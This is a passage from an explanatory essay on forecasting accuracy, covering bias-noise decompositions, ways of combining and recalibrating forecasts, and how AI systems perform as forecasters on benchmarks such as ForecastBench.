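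These figures measure confidence and don't show whether people expected too much change. Satopää and colleagues separated the two with their model of bias, information and noise. In the model, every event has a hidden total of all the signals for and against it, and the event happens if that total is above zero. Each forecaster works from a personal reading of the signals. Bias is the average difference between the readings and the true totals. Information is the part of a reading that varies with the true total, and noise is the part that varies for unrelated reasons, such as attention to irrelevant news. It follows from the model that:

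average forecast = Φ((*m* + bias) / √(1 + noise))

Here *m* is the average of the hidden totals, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a value on the hidden scale into a probability. For people who worked alone without training, *m* was −0.89, which corresponds to a base rate of 19%. Their bias was 0.46 and their noise was 0.91, which gives the average forecast of 38% mentioned at the start. For people with training, the bias was 0.45 and the noise was 0.70, which gives an average forecast of 37%.

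The next table applies the same formula to the other groups. It also shows how much each component contributed to the gain in accuracy, as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score. The effect of changing one component depends on the other two, so Satopää and colleagues changed them in every possible order and averaged the results.

| Change | Average forecast of change | Gain from less bias | Gain from more information | Gain from less noise |
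|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training people who work alone | 38% to 37% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people in teams | 35% to 34% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 38% to 35% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 36% to 32% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Replacing trained teams with superforecasters | 31% to 21% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The base rate was between 17% and 20% in all five comparisons, so even trained teams greatly overestimated the probability of change. The Good Judgment Project designed its training to reduce biases such as base-rate neglect, but almost all of the benefit came from reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that training helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers. For example, someone who understands that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1 is less likely to switch between them at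 random.

Teamwork was the only treatment that clearly reduced bias, probably because forecasters who expected dramatic change had to defend that view to teammates who didn't. Moore and colleagues warn that these teams were unusual because their only goal was accuracy and their members had no need to get along. Members of a workplace committee might agree with their boss to protect their careers.

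Superforecasters had almost no bias, but the organisers selected them for past accuracy, so their results don't show that a treatment could reduce bias as much in other people. The estimate of how much less biased they were than trained teams is also imprecise. In the last ten days before a question closed, superforecasters became too sure that nothing would change. Satopää and colleagues think competition may explain this. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but enters 0.5% will usually get a slightly better score, and may accept the risk of a rare large loss for a chance at first place.

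The trials also can't show how much of the gain came from base rates, because the training taught several techniques at once. And a lack of bias on one subject doesn't carry over to another. Superforecasters were the best-calibrated group on political change, yet in 2022 they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

### Combining forecasts

Averaging is the simplest way to combine forecasts, but the average tends to be too close to 50% because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose four people give an event 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and a fifth gives it 60%. The average is about 15%, and the median is 4%. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives about 7%, which still gives the fifth forecast some weight.

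Satopää and colleagues measured how plain averaging affected the accuracy of untrained forecasters' predictions. Averaging reduced noise, which improved the Brier score by about 0.07, but it also added bias and lost some information, which worsened the score by 0.02, for a net improvement of about 0.05. Averaging on an unbounded scale avoided most of the added bias but did not remove the bias the forecasters already had.

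More forecasters don't help with that either. If everyone shares one error and each person also makes an independent error of their own, then for *n* people:

mean squared error = (shared error)² + (typical individual error)² / *n*

If forecasters share an error of 10 percentage points and each also has an individual error of 20, one forecaster is typically off by about 22 points. The average of 25 forecasters is off by about 11 points, and the average of 1,000 is still off by 10.

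An average of forecasts can also be too cautious when the forecasters know different things. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each learns a separate fact that is three times as likely if the event will happen. Each then forecasts 75%, so their average is also 75%. But someone who knew all three facts would multiply the odds by 27 and forecast 96%. Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the average away from 50%. If all three people had learned the same fact, 75% would be right and no correction would be needed.

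The Good Judgment Project combined forecasts on the log-odds scale, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It then extremized the result, moving it closer to 0% or 100%, by an amount estimated from past questions. Mellers and colleagues report that this rule beat other methods in all four years and was up to 60% more accurate than a simple average of forecasts from a control group. The combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time.

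Extremizing also happened to move the political forecasts in the right direction. Most of the changes in the tournament were unlikely, and forecasters gave them probabilities that were too high but usually below 50%. Extremizing lowers such forecasts by pushing them away from 50%. For example, doubling the log-odds turns 38% into 27%, much closer to the base rate of 19%. This explains why Satopää and colleagues found that an extremizing method could reduce bias, particularly in forecasts made well in advance, even though it contains no term for bias.

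Doubling the log-odds would have made the worst AI forecasts worse. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, and it happened within three years. The adjustment would have lowered their forecast to about 0.06%, or one in 1,800.

Prediction markets combine forecasts without a formula, since people who spot an error can trade on it. Satopää and colleagues studied two markets from the tournament's second year and found that they reduced bias and noise and drew more information from the crowd. The markets did better than any statistical method that didn't use past results. However, the traders were volunteers in a research project, and these results don't contradict evidence that prices on commercial exchanges often overstate unlikely outcomes.

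Some questions won't resolve for decades, so nobody can reward the forecasters for accuracy. One substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. In experiments by Ezra Karger and others, it produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did on questions that had resolved. But in a second experiment, seven of the 19 participants who answered a follow-up survey said they hadn't always reported their true beliefs. The method can also give forecasters a reason to repeat a shared error. If nearly everyone underestimates AI, a participant who knows better still has a reason to give the low figure, because the other group probably will.

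### Recalibration

A common formula for recalibration has the same form as the one Le used to test market prices:

log-odds(*p*′) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(*p*)

Here *p* is the original forecast and *p*′ is the corrected one. The number *a* corrects direction by moving every forecast up or down. The number *b* corrects confidence. Values of *b* above 1 move forecasts away from 50%, as in extremizing, and values below 1 move them towards it. The table shows one correction of each kind.

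| Original forecast | Direction only (*a* = −0.81, *b* = 1) | Confidence only (*a* = 0, *b* = 2.2) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 31% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 95.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 99.2% |

The second correction comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which examined 1,514 forecasts that a government intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, and experts later judged whether the event had happened. In 94% of cases the forecast was on the right side of 50%. The average forecast was within one percentage point of the share of events that happened, so overall the analysts did not systematically overestimate or underestimate how likely events were. But they were underconfident, especially on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers.

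Mandel and Barnes tried values of *b* between 1 and 3 and found that 2.2 worked best. It reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simpler version, which used only the numbers on the unit's own scale, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. In that version, 75% became 90% and 10% became zero. This would be dangerous for rare disasters, because an official who sees 0% has no reason to prepare.

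This improvement is overstated because Mandel and Barnes chose *b* using the same forecasts they then corrected. The overstatement is probably small, since they estimated only one number from 1,514 forecasts. They also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous.

Satopää and colleagues tested a similar formula more strictly on the tournament's combined forecasts. For each question, they fitted the correction to all the other questions and then applied it to the one left out. In their most elaborate method, recalibration provided essentially all the reduction in bias. Recalibration alone did about as well as more complicated methods that also weighted forecasters by their records. It sometimes added noise to forecasts made long before a question closed, probably because the formula had fitted chance patterns in the past data.

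The right correction also depends on whose forecasts are being corrected. When individuals in the tournament said 95%, they were right 90% of the time, so their forecasts need a *b* of about 0.75. Using the intelligence analysts' 2.2 instead would turn 95% into 99.8% and make the overconfidence worse. But combined forecasts from the same tournament needed a *b* above 1, because averaging had made them too cautious.

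The subject of the forecasts matters even more. The first correction in the table fits a forecaster who gives a 20% chance to political events that happen 10% of the time. It changes the odds from 1:4 to 1:9, so *a* is ln(4/9), or −0.81. Suppose the same person gives a 10% chance to an AI system reaching a certain score, and results like this happen 30% of the time. The correction lowers the forecast to 4.7% when it should raise it. The expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.27. If the system reaches the score, the logarithmic score worsens from 2.3 to 3.1. The right correction for these AI questions would be an *a* of about +1.35, which turns 10% into 30%.

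Corrections have to be fitted separately for each type of question, because opposite errors can cancel out when the questions are pooled. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 100 political events, of which 10 happen, and to each of 100 AI results, of which 30 happen. In total, 40 of the 200 happen, which matches the 20% forecast, so a formula fitted to all 200 would make no correction even though the forecasts are off by ten percentage points on both subjects. Something similar happened when Prieto pooled all the questions in the 2019 Metaculus tournament and found no bias.

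But splitting the questions leaves less data for each correction. Even with 100 independent political questions, the estimate of −0.81 has a 95% range from about −1.5 to −0.2, so the corrected figure for a 10% forecast could be anywhere from 2.5% to 9%. If the 100 events came in groups of ten that all happened or all didn't, the range would include upward as well as downward corrections. Fewer than 100 AI questions have resolved, and they often depend on the same advances. A cautious forecaster would apply only part of the correction until more questions have resolved. Satopää and colleagues recommend a statistical version of this, which shrinks the correction when its data are weak.

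A correction based on past errors can also make new forecasts worse. A large upward correction based on how badly the 2022 tournament underestimated AI would have worsened three of the AI Digest survey's five median benchmark forecasts for 2025. Two of those three were almost exactly right, and the other was already too high. According to Astral Codex Ten, some experts regard the underestimates since 2022 as one large correlated miss and don't expect them to continue. If they are right, forecasters who correct for those misses will start to overestimate progress.

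### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have improved quickly as forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reviews the early results. In 2023 Schoenegger and Park found that GPT-4's forecasts in a live tournament were not significantly better than answering 50% to every question. A year later, Schoenegger and colleagues averaged the forecasts of twelve language models and could not distinguish their accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people. Models that could search the news were also approaching the accuracy of human crowds but were still less accurate than superforecasters.

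By July 2026 the best AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews the reasoning and gives the final probability. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also did not differ significantly from the superforecasters in accuracy.

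ForecastBench has two kinds of question. It generates the first kind automatically from data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Computers have a clear advantage on these because they can look up past values, and AI systems matched superforecasters on them in May. The second kind comes from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often concerns unusual events that require more judgement. Cassi's system now ranks above the superforecasters' median on these too.

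This evidence has some weaknesses. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another system that equalled the superforecasters, also calls ForecastBench a relatively easy test.

A good overall score doesn't show that a system is unbiased. PaLM 2, the Google model that Pratt and colleagues tested in 2024, scored well partly because it tended to give low probabilities. Schoenegger and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their twelve models, whose average forecast was above 50% although only about half of the events happened. The ForecastBench rankings measure accuracy, so they can't show whether the newer systems are still biased in either direction.

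The effect of asking a question and its opposite is easy to check with AI systems, because a model can answer the second question without remembering its first answer. Averaging PaLM 2's direct answers with those implied by its answers about the opposite events gives 32.5%, almost the same as the human traders' 33%. Asking both ways removed the lean towards low numbers, at least on average. It wouldn't remove a mistaken belief, such as expecting AI progress to slow down, because that belief would affect both answers.

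Changes to the prompt have had mixed results. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast, which improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. Astral Codex Ten asked experts at the Forecasting Research Institute whether a model would forecast AI better if told to adopt the views of people who expect very rapid progress. They said the model just raises its figures for all AI questions without working out what those views imply. Such a prompt acts like a positive *a* in the recalibration formula, but nobody has fitted the size of its effect to past results.

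Different models may also make the same mistakes. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. They could have agreed without sharing errors, because many matches have an obvious favourite and all four models searched the web for evidence. But models that read the same articles and learned from similar data provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would. Averaging four equally accurate models reduces the mean squared error by 75% if their errors are independent, but by only 15% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

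AI forecasters seem to share the human tendency to underestimate AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI claimed to have solved one. One miss is weak evidence, but it suggests that replacing human forecasters with AI won't automatically correct the errors in forecasts of AI progress.

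AI systems are also weak at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

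Some errors on conditional questions show up before anything resolves, because the answers have to fit together:

P(crash) = P(win) × P(crash if win) + P(loss) × P(crash if loss)

Suppose a system gives the party a 50% chance of winning, and puts the chance of a crash at 30% if the party wins and 25% if it loses. The overall chance of a crash must then be 27.5%. If the system answers 20% when asked directly for the overall chance, at least one of its four answers is wrong.

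Even consistent answers may not show what causes what. A weak economy could both help the opposition win and lead to a crash, so a crash would be more likely after an opposition victory even if the victory did nothing to cause it. An AI system can make separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, such as a strong or weak economy before the vote, a task that would be tedious for people. Researchers at the institute are testing this approach with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome changes.
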